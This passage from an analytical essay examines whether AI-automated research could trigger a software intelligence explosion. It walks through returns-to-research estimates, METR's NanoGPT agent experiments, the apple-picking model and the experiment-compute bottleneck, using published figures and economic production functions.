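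Ability without cheaper running costs has the opposite problem. A model that can do more of the tasks, but costs as much to run as before, spreads the same compute over more work. Tadepalli concludes that a software intelligence explosion has to meet two conditions:

λη ÷ β > 1 and λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β) > 1

When the technology level A rises by 1 percent, research output per unit of compute rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ percent. σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The first condition is the earlier threshold for r, applied to inference efficiency. The second requires automation to spread fast enough, which is harder when tasks substitute poorly for each other. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for missing the other. In his calibration, the efficiency condition is usually the tighter one, but he leaves out any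 shortage of compute for training or experiments.

An experiment by the AI evaluation organisation METR gives some support to the worry about numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human labour on the same problem fell much more slowly. Running more copies of those agents would not have achieved much. However, the experiment covers only one task, and the agents' curve comes from a single run.

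### More capable models

A company can also use a better training method to get a more capable model from the same training compute. The improvement then has to pass through two further links before it speeds up research: efficiency has to raise capability, and capability has to raise research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a one percent change in another. They find that progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if

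return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The condition follows from the Jones equation. Write u for the response of research effort to capability and s for the response of capability to efficiency. If efficiency rises by 1 percent, capability rises by s percent and research effort by u × s percent. The extra effort raises the growth rate by λ × u × s percent, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by β percent. The first effect is larger if

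(λ ÷ β) × u × s > 1

so the "return to research" is r again. The simple loop with more copies is the special case in which u × s equals 1, because there a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds exactly 1 percent to research effort.

The two routes can also work together. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat inference efficiency as a separate stock with its own loop, whose contribution adds to that of capability. The extra copies can therefore raise the total above the threshold when capability alone would fall short. For Tadepalli, neither route can make up for the other, but his condition describes where the loops end up, while theirs describes how strong the loops are at one moment. If some tasks still need humans, extra copies help at first and then help less and less, which is also how Cunningham and colleagues read the NanoGPT result.

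### Where the scaling law comes in

The scaling law enters through the third factor, s. If efficiency and compute are fully interchangeable, capability depends only on their product, effective compute. Doubling efficiency then has the same effect as doubling training compute. A scaling law measures the effect of increasing training compute with the method held fixed, so under this assumption s is the slope of the scaling law. The assumption would fail if some methods saved more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

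On this route, scaling laws are relevant to the case against an intelligence explosion, because a shallower slope makes acceleration harder for a given capability scale and a given u. But the slope has no meaning until someone chooses that scale.

Elo ratings in chess are logarithms of a more basic measure of a player's strength. In Ord's example, the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly over time, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen roughly exponentially.

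The choice of capability scale cancels out of the three-factor condition. Suppose researchers measure capability by the square of their old score. A 1 percent gain in efficiency now raises measured capability by twice the percentage it did before, so s doubles. But a 1 percent gain on the new scale is half as much real improvement, so it adds half as much research effort, and u halves. The product of s and u is therefore unchanged. It is the percentage by which research effort rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent.

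If r is 1, a model trained with twice the effective compute must therefore at least double total research effort to meet the condition. If r is 2, it must increase research effort by only about 40 percent. Loss, accuracy and benchmark scores no longer appear in the condition.

This changes what the 20th power in Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* implies for self-improvement. On his accuracy scale, 1 percent more compute raises accuracy by only 0.05 percent, so s is 0.05. The earlier calculation, in which progress slowed almost to a halt, assumed that the AI's effort grew in proportion to its accuracy. That sets u at 1, and software research would then accelerate only if r were above 20, which is very unlikely. But if research effort grows in step with effective compute, u is 20 on the accuracy scale, and r only has to exceed 1. The scaling exponent is the same in both cases, so the pessimistic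 result came from the assumption about u, which no scaling law tests.

Whether capability is accelerating still depends on the scale used to measure it. Exponential growth on one scale is linear growth on its logarithm, so faster growth in software efficiency may not look like faster growth in capability. Cunningham and colleagues account for this with a fourth term, which captures any change in the slope as efficiency grows. They put it near zero because the relation between benchmark capability and the logarithm of compute has stayed close to linear over many orders of magnitude.

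### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent observed

Cunningham and colleagues quantify the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score. The third factor is then the number of ECI points gained per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and a regression across published models gives about 6.5. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 4.5 points.

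For the return to research they use 1. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, by the 2024 estimate of Ho and colleagues, and research effort seems to have roughly tripled too. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. What remains is the response of research effort to capability:

1 × u × 6.5 > 1, so u must exceed about 0.15

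One extra ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

The actual figure comes from a survey, for lack of better data. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. Compounded evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent a point. An average of 15 percent a point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

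Nine percent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. Research also needs compute for experiments, so a company whose engineers write code four times as fast doesn't necessarily get four times as much research done.

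A second way of estimating u, based on how much extra inference compute a more capable model is worth, also gives a low figure. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 percent more inference compute, as if the company could run that many more copies. But AI labour is only one input to research, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply this by the share of research spending that goes on inference. For u to reach 0.15, that share would have to be half if a point is worth 30 percent more compute, and the entire budget if it is worth 15 percent. No company publishes the share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments, but it may be growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

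If research were fully automated, with AI labour as its only input, u × s would be between 1 and 2, and a return to research of 1 would be just enough or more than enough. Today's estimate is low mostly because much of research still consists of other inputs.

The biggest weakness of the 9 percent figure is that it averages over more than a year, whereas the condition is about the next point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added far more to research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If, for illustration, the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those 8 would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold, even though the average over all 16 would still be 9 percent.

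The 15 percent is uncertain as well. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as Anson Ho now guesses, and research effort threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. The 9 percent figure would then be above the threshold instead of below it. If research effort has grown faster than threefold, the threshold is higher. The slope of 6.5 could also be too steep. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a regression that doesn't separate the two overstates the effect of compute. A smaller slope would raise the threshold.

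The best reading of these numbers is that a self-sustaining acceleration had probably not begun by the time of the calculation, though how close it was is unknown. In a note for METR, where both work, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also judge that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but that newer systems are likely getting close.

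AI could cross the threshold without getting better at everything, because the loop runs only through the capabilities that help with AI research, while the ECI averages over many kinds of test. Cunningham and colleagues think any near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow, with models improving quickly at tasks a computer can check, such as optimizing code, and more slowly elsewhere.

### What this does to the scaling-law argument

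The argument from scaling laws needs more than a steep curve. To counter the route through more copies, its defenders would have to show that r is below 1 for inference efficiency, or that tasks only humans can do will hold research back. They would have to show that a model with twice the effective compute adds too little research to counter the route through better models. The scaling law's slope is one of the three factors in that second route, and choosing a different scale would change the slope without changing anything about the AI.

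People who expect an intelligence explosion have a similar gap in their argument. An r above 1 is enough for an explosion if AI does all the research and its output grows in proportion to efficiency. Until both conditions hold, the middle factor matters just as much, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it. They suggest that AI companies measure it with randomized trials. For example, a company could give some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much progress each group makes.

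## How large are the returns to software research?

Analysts estimate r, the returns to software research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. The published central estimates range from 0.83 to 1.89, on both sides of the threshold of 1.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The method comes from the Jones equation. Suppose that efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. Then the extra effort each year, weighted by λ, must exactly offset the extra difficulty, weighted by β:

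λ × growth rate of research input = β × growth rate of efficiency

Dividing both sides by β and by the growth of research input gives

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

This works only if growth has been steady. If progress has been speeding up, research input has been growing faster than steady progress required, so the ratio is lower than the true r. The ratio is too high if progress has been slowing down.

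Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assume steady growth because for most kinds of AI they have only an average rate of progress and no year-by-year record. They consider the evidence for steady growth quite weak. Progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, in which case the method understates r.

They also give growth rates for OpenAI after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. The training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year, while OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. As natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, these rates are 1.1 and 0.85. If staff are the only input,

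r = 1.1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.3

But researchers also need chips for their experiments, and OpenAI's spending on compute grew faster than its staff, by about 3.7-fold a year, or 1.3 in logarithms. Ho and Whitfill weight each input by its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute made up 59 percent. A more careful count raises this to about 75 percent, and they settle on two thirds:

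growth of research input = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96

Counting experiment compute as an input therefore moves r from well above the threshold to just below it, even though the facts about software haven't changed. For an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, r is lower still, because only the labour input can grow. In Ho and Whitfill's baseline case, r falls by another factor of three, to about 0.3, though this drop depends on how easily extra labour can replace missing compute.

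It is also unclear whose labour to count. OpenAI's researchers draw on work done elsewhere. For example, the transformer's residual connections, which let information skip past layers of the network, draw heavily on research in computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the growth of research input and raise r. Tadepalli cites growth of only 23 percent a year in research and engineering staff across the whole sector. If efficiency tripled each year, r would then be above 5. This is surely too high, since much of the sector's work has nothing to do with language models, but the right denominator could be well below the growth of a single company's payroll.

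Using headcounts can also overestimate r. If AI tools have already made each researcher more productive, effective research input has grown faster than the number of staff.

### The published estimates

Forethought has published two of the main estimates. The first is in Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's March 2025 report, which has the toy example of AIs writing research papers. The second is in Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025). The table below lists their figures with the others, most of which Tadepalli collected.

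| Estimate | Domain | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson), 2025 | Several kinds of AI | – | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden), 2025 | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
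| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The chess estimate is the only one with a central figure below 1, and it rests on the best record of progress. Chess engines have Elo ratings for every year, so Erdil and colleagues could track progress over time instead of relying on one average rate. But its range includes 1, and a chess engine has little in common with a language model.

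Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models is the most favourable to an explosion, and its 90 percent interval lies entirely above 1. They measured research input by counting published papers on language processing and deep learning, which is a weak proxy for research that consists largely of training models. The estimate also does not account for fixed experiment compute. Dividing it by three to adjust for this, as in their baseline case, gives 0.63.

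Ho and Whitfill also find it odd that some earlier estimates put λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, despite any duplicated work. The data are too thin to separate λ from β, but Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio of the two can be estimated more reliably than either exponent alone.

Eth and Davidson's range is wide partly because AI software has improved at different speeds in different areas. OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every four to six months for translation, and every 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, Eth and Davidson had one estimate that training efficiency doubled about every eight months and another that the cost of running a finished model halved about every four months. They used the midpoint, six months.

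An analysis of algorithms in general, most of them unrelated to AI, found that on problems with very large datasets, close to half of the algorithm families had hardly improved in decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. So r describes a particular field in a particular period. A field that has had high returns for ten years may be about to run out of easy gains, and this could not be predicted from its past value of r.

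Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 measures something slightly different from the other estimates. They hold experiment compute fixed from the start and reduce r to reflect labour's limited contribution, so their figure already includes the kind of deduction that pushes Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. They also adjust r for AI becoming smarter over time as well as more numerous. They give about a 60 percent chance that software progress would keep accelerating after full automation, at least at first, but say their results depend heavily on guesswork.

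In their simulations, r falls with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at an assumed ceiling on what software can do. Even so, they find about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years would. Part of that acceleration would happen whatever the value of r, because automation causes a one-time jump in the pace of software progress, which they put at eightfold in the median case.

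### Tadepalli's two returns

Tadepalli's model replaces the single r with separate conditions on the efficiency of automated research and on the share of research tasks that AI can do, because each factor separately caps research output.

His baseline elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, which means that abundant work on one task only partly makes up for scarce work on another. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited compute raises research output to only about six times what the humans could produce alone. If AI can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370 times.

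Efficiency limits total output because it determines how many automated researchers the chips can run. Output cannot exceed what all the humans and AIs would produce if they each worked where they were most useful.

Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each. For efficiency he combines four estimates, giving half of the weight to the falling cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. After he removes the effect of cheaper hardware, that cost fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. The other half comes from three estimates based on training compute. Together they give a growth rate of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold, compared with 0.86 for staff at the leading companies:

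efficiency return = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The four estimates differ widely. The running-cost figure alone would give a return of about 1.4. The lowest estimate, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training, would give about 0.1.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimates the share that is automated indirectly. He starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half of the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. He then estimates how the hours of research work divide between short and long tasks. Under the distribution he fits, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the threshold.

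That second return is uncertain because it depends on the tasks longer than four hours, and there are only 15 of them. When Tadepalli instead fits the distribution to all tasks longer than one hour, the return drops to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context, which much real research lacks. Taken literally, the fit implies that after a year of growth at the recent pace, AI could do all but about a twelfth of the work that only humans could do at the start of the year. That is hard to reconcile with companies more than doubling their staff each year.

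To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges. The results were:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only the automated share grows fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency grows fast enough | 7% |
| Neither grows fast enough | 7% |

The 49 percent figure depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, so he warns against reading it as the probability of an intelligence explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80 percent of the draws. At his central values, an efficiency return about 6 percent lower would prevent an explosion.

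The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24 percent. The model produced an explosion in 85 percent of the draws in the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

By design, the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so the 49 percent figure is probably too high if those shortages matter. But the figure may be too low for two other reasons. AI never takes over every task in the model, and research judgement better than any human's counts only as a gain in efficiency on tasks that AI can already do.

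### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

Almost all of these estimates are for research done by humans. Applying them to research done by AI assumes that returns to AI labour diminish at the same rate as returns to human labour. The NanoGPT experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite gives some reason to doubt this.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight chips in the shortest time. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the record from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR (2026) first estimated how much human labour this progress took. Two of the most prolific contributors recalled how long they had spent on six of their improvements, and an AI judge estimated the effort behind the others from the code and discussion. A 1 percent speed-up took around 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

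The effort needed for further improvement hardly changed while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones equation, this would put β close to zero, meaning that research on this problem was barely getting harder, and r would be very large. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The effort estimates are also weak, because they leave out most of the background research that contributors drew on.

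METR then gave six AI models the March 2026 record, which took about 86 seconds, and allowed each up to five days and $10,000 to try to improve it. The budget covered the cost of running the AI and its experiments. METR summarised each run by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human and the agent would achieve the same speed-up. The agent would achieve more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

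Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 made no real progress, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5 percent. GPT-5.5 reached about 1 percent, which gave it a horizon of $2,300. Each speed-up was equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

The horizon is the point at which agents fall behind humans, but agents can keep improving beyond it. The newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, though each doubling of spending bought roughly the same improvement as the last. Plotted against dollars, their performance rises quickly and then flattens, much like the training-compute curves, while human performance keeps rising.

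Measuring the agents' work by a percentage also overstates its usefulness. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70 percent of the ideas were good enough to accept, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would help little with other models. Human contributors more often changed the network's design or the software around it.

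The dollar figures are sensitive to the estimate of human costs. The horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a human needs only $1,000 for a 1 percent speed-up, and rises to $14,400 if a human needs $10,000. METR's set-up also wasted money, with experiments making up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR doubts, however, that a cheaper set-up would have produced much larger speed-ups. The agents worked alone, so the experiment cannot measure how much they help the people they work with.

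Newer models do much better in a related contest about the choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ranks 18 models by how much of a fixed gap they closed in 153 autonomous runs. Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent, while Claude Fable 5 closed 82 percent. About half of Fable 5's improvement came after the first 24 hours, so a fixed spending limit of a few thousand dollars would make it appear to stall earlier than it did.

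### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why an agent can beat a human at first and still fall behind. They compare improvements to apples on a tree. A human can reach all of them. A robot picks faster, but it can reach only the low ones. With h as the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

h × e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) × e^(−px)

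where x is human effort, y is robot effort, and p and q are the rates at which each finds apples. Robot effort appears only in the part of the formula that covers the low apples. However much of it a company buys, the share 1 − h stays on the tree until a human comes along.

Suppose the robot can reach 30 percent of the apples on the tree, and each run picks nine tenths of those still within reach. The first run picks 27 percent of the tree, and the second adds only 2.7 percent. A human who picked 27 percent in the first week would pick another 20 percent in the second, so one run matches one week of human work, but two runs fall well short of two weeks.

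This would seriously weaken the argument that cheap copies of an AI can replace a research staff. An r estimated from human work describes people who can find all the available improvements, so it overstates what more copies of a limited agent could achieve. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new model to bring a burst of progress as it finds improvements its predecessor couldn't, after which it makes sense to go back to paying humans.

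There is evidence of such bursts outside the speedrun. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on a small language model that he had already tuned by hand. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by about 11 percent. Karpathy said the changes were real but not yet groundbreaking research. By comparison, a human contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun developed the Muon optimizer, which alone cut the speedrun's training time by 21 percent. Developers now use Muon to train large language models.

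The model still allows for an intelligence explosion. Improvements to AI software produce a more capable successor, which can find improvements that its predecessor could not. Progress sustains itself if each gain in capability makes enough new improvements possible to produce an even larger gain in the next system. Whether it does depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current system's ability, and nobody has measured that.

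Cunningham and Shetty expect many easy gains where experiments are quick and cheap, such as finding better prompts or tools for a finished model. They expect fewer in pretraining, where testing whether an idea works at full scale is expensive. New models also arrive so often that bursts of improvement may add up to steady progress. It matters less that one model stops improving if a stronger one replaces it within months.

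### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) expects friction to weaken the self-improvement loop throughout AI development. He agrees that models will become central to building their successors, but argues that the more agents and compute a company applies to a problem, the more repetition and loss it gets. He expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

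In the Jones equation, repetition lowers λ. With β at 0.5, a drop in λ from 0.6 to 0.3 would reduce r from 1.2 to 0.6, enough to turn acceleration into slowdown. GPT-5.5's 650 variants fit Lambert's description well. But repetition depends partly on how a company organises its agents, and the public evidence doesn't show how λ for a large group of agents compares with λ for a human research staff.

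Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of other technologies but sees no sign of runaway acceleration. He also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that each further step takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace.

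Naam refers to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose calibration gave a productivity gain of 9 percent per ECI point, while the loop needs 15 percent. That gap is less than twofold. Naam's is much wider, and the treatment of compute could account for the difference. If labour is only a third of research input, as in Ho and Whitfill's accounting, the fourfold productivity gain behind the 9 percent raises total research effort by only about 60 percent. Over the same 16 ECI points, that is about 3 percent per point, a fifth of what the loop needs. A twofold productivity gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, gives about 1.5 percent per point, or a tenth of what the loop needs.

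This illustration uses published figures to arrive at Naam's range, but it is not his own calculation. It suggests that accepting a gap of 5 to 10 times largely means accepting that research input is mostly compute rather than labour, so the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption.

The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, calls himself agnostic. He finds the case cogent but notes that it rests on many assumptions. He also questions how much the dispute matters in practice, since he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects even without runaway self-improvement.

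Another reply is that progress has accelerated on one measure, contrary to the claim that there is no acceleration. In the data Tadepalli uses, METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. It is unclear from these figures whether AI's own contribution caused the speedup.

The most important objection is that the loop's current strength poorly predicts its strength after full automation. Naam doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, but today's productivity gains come from tools that help human researchers with part of their work. If AI did all the work, the loop could become several times stronger without any change in r. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

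## Will automated researchers run short of compute for experiments?

Full automation would give an AI company far more research labour but no more chips. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether an idea for training a model will work, so they have to test it, which uses compute. Suppose a company with 1,000 human researchers adds 99,000 automated ones. The same chips must now serve a hundred times as many researchers and also run the automated ones, so each researcher gets less than a hundredth of the experiment compute that a human had before.

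Tom Davidson sets out this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), though he does not ultimately accept it. The objection is that good planning gets more out of the available compute, but only up to a point. Research would then slow down rather than continue at a very fast, steady pace, because ideas get harder to find and each further gain takes more experiments than the last.

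The objection is that a fixed stock of chips could hold research back, however many researchers the chips can run. The exponent of 0.05 doesn't apply here, because the compute is used to test ideas rather than to enlarge a model. The news site The Decoder reports that even in Anthropic's own scenario of full recursive self-improvement, compute is the one remaining limit on the pace.

### Where the compute goes

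Exploratory work already takes most of the compute that AI companies use for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only around a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The rest covers experiments at various scales, basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models, so the share for experiments alone is somewhat lower. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they rely on projections for the last months of the year.

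The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
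| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation performed. Chips sit idle while researchers wait between runs, fix bugs and restart failed jobs, whereas a company keeps them busy during a final training run. Automated researchers, who work around the clock, could use some of that idle time.

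Anthropic has begun to publish a different breakdown of its compute use. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that the public should be able to track three things, one of which is how compute is allocated. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), research driven by AI took about 12 percent of the company's R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20, and safety work took about 6 percent. R&D also accounts for most of Anthropic's total compute spending. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

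So Anthropic could give AI-driven research about eight times as much compute without buying more chips, but only by taking that compute from its researchers' other work. Any further increase would require better software or more hardware.

### How well can labour replace experiments?

How much the fixed stock of chips matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. In Tadepalli's model σ applied to different research tasks. Here the two inputs are research labour and experiment compute. Economists usually combine such inputs with a constant-elasticity production function:

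F = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

F is research effort, the quantity called I in the Jones equation. K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and a is the weight on compute. If σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in a fixed proportion, like lorries and drivers. As σ rises, it becomes easier to make up for a lack of one input with more of the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^a × L^(1−a).

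Take equal weights, set both inputs to 1, and then multiply labour by 100 while compute stays put:

- σ = 0.5: F = 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/100) ≈ 2
- σ = 1: F = √100 = 10
- σ = 2: F = (½ + ½ × √100)² ≈ 30

With the same hundredfold increase in researchers, research effort rises twofold or thirtyfold depending on σ. The gap widens as labour grows:

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times | Ceiling |
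|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

When σ is below 1, adding labour alone can raise research effort by at most a factor of (1/a)^(σ/(1−σ)). If the speed of progress is proportional to research effort, this is also the largest possible speed-up.

The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7 for American manufacturing. Epoch AI's researchers have argued that if AI research is similar, a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Davidson reports that estimates from across the economy imply ceilings between 2 and about 100.

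Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ does to the condition for an explosion when AI can do all the labour and the chips are fixed. In the notation of the Jones equation:

- if σ is above 1, progress explodes when r > 1;
- if σ is exactly 1, it explodes when (1 − a) × r > 1;
- if σ is below 1, it explodes only when β is negative.

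The first case is the familiar threshold. The second is the one Ho and Whitfill used in their baseline, where they divided r by three because they gave labour a weight of one third. In the last case r doesn't help, because the ceiling stops research effort from growing. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research went on, and if they did, a fixed team of humans could set one off without any AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, and the record of every field in the earlier estimates is evidence against it.

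### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They used the fact that a company trying to minimize costs will shift towards whichever input gets cheaper, and will shift further if the inputs replace each other easily. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, the company will use about three times as much compute per researcher at σ = 0.5, and a hundred times as much at σ = 2. On a logarithmic plot of compute per researcher against relative price, σ is the slope.

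Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, with headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute. They fitted two versions of the model. The first uses research compute directly and gives σ = 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The second instead uses the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. It gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes the two inputs near-perfect complements, like lorries and drivers.

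The choice of version decides the result because the price of compute relative to labour falls in one version and rises in the other. If the input is arithmetic operations, it became much cheaper over the decade while wages did not, and companies bought so much more of it that compute's share of research spending rose. Companies behave this way when compute replaces labour easily. If the input is experiments at a fixed fraction of frontier scale, it became more expensive relative to a researcher, because training runs grew faster than operations got cheaper. Companies kept paying for these experiments and their share of spending rose with their price, which is how companies behave when labour can't replace experiments.

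Neither estimate is solid. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, so the estimate depends entirely on how headcount changed. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Wu and Denain later estimated that everything other than final runs cost about nine times as much as those runs, which suggests that the assumed ratio is far too low. The error would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over the years.

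The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold.

They note that the data for the first version are better. But they also point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left σ about where it was. Instead, σ fell from 2.58 to roughly zero. That is a good reason to doubt the first version, though the second could also be wrong if both leave out something important. The two versions differ on how large an experiment must be before it is informative about a frontier model.

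### Getting more from each experiment

Several of Davidson's replies bear on that question and don't depend on labour replacing experiments. If automated researchers can get more useful results out of the same chips, K in the formula grows and the ceiling rises in proportion. At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in useful experiments would lift the ceiling from 2 to 200.

The most important of these replies is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can train a test model of a given capability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many such tests. It can also run twice as many automated researchers. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, just as it does in the simple loop when the number of copies doubles. The threshold is therefore still r > 1, and the experiment bottleneck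 does not affect it.

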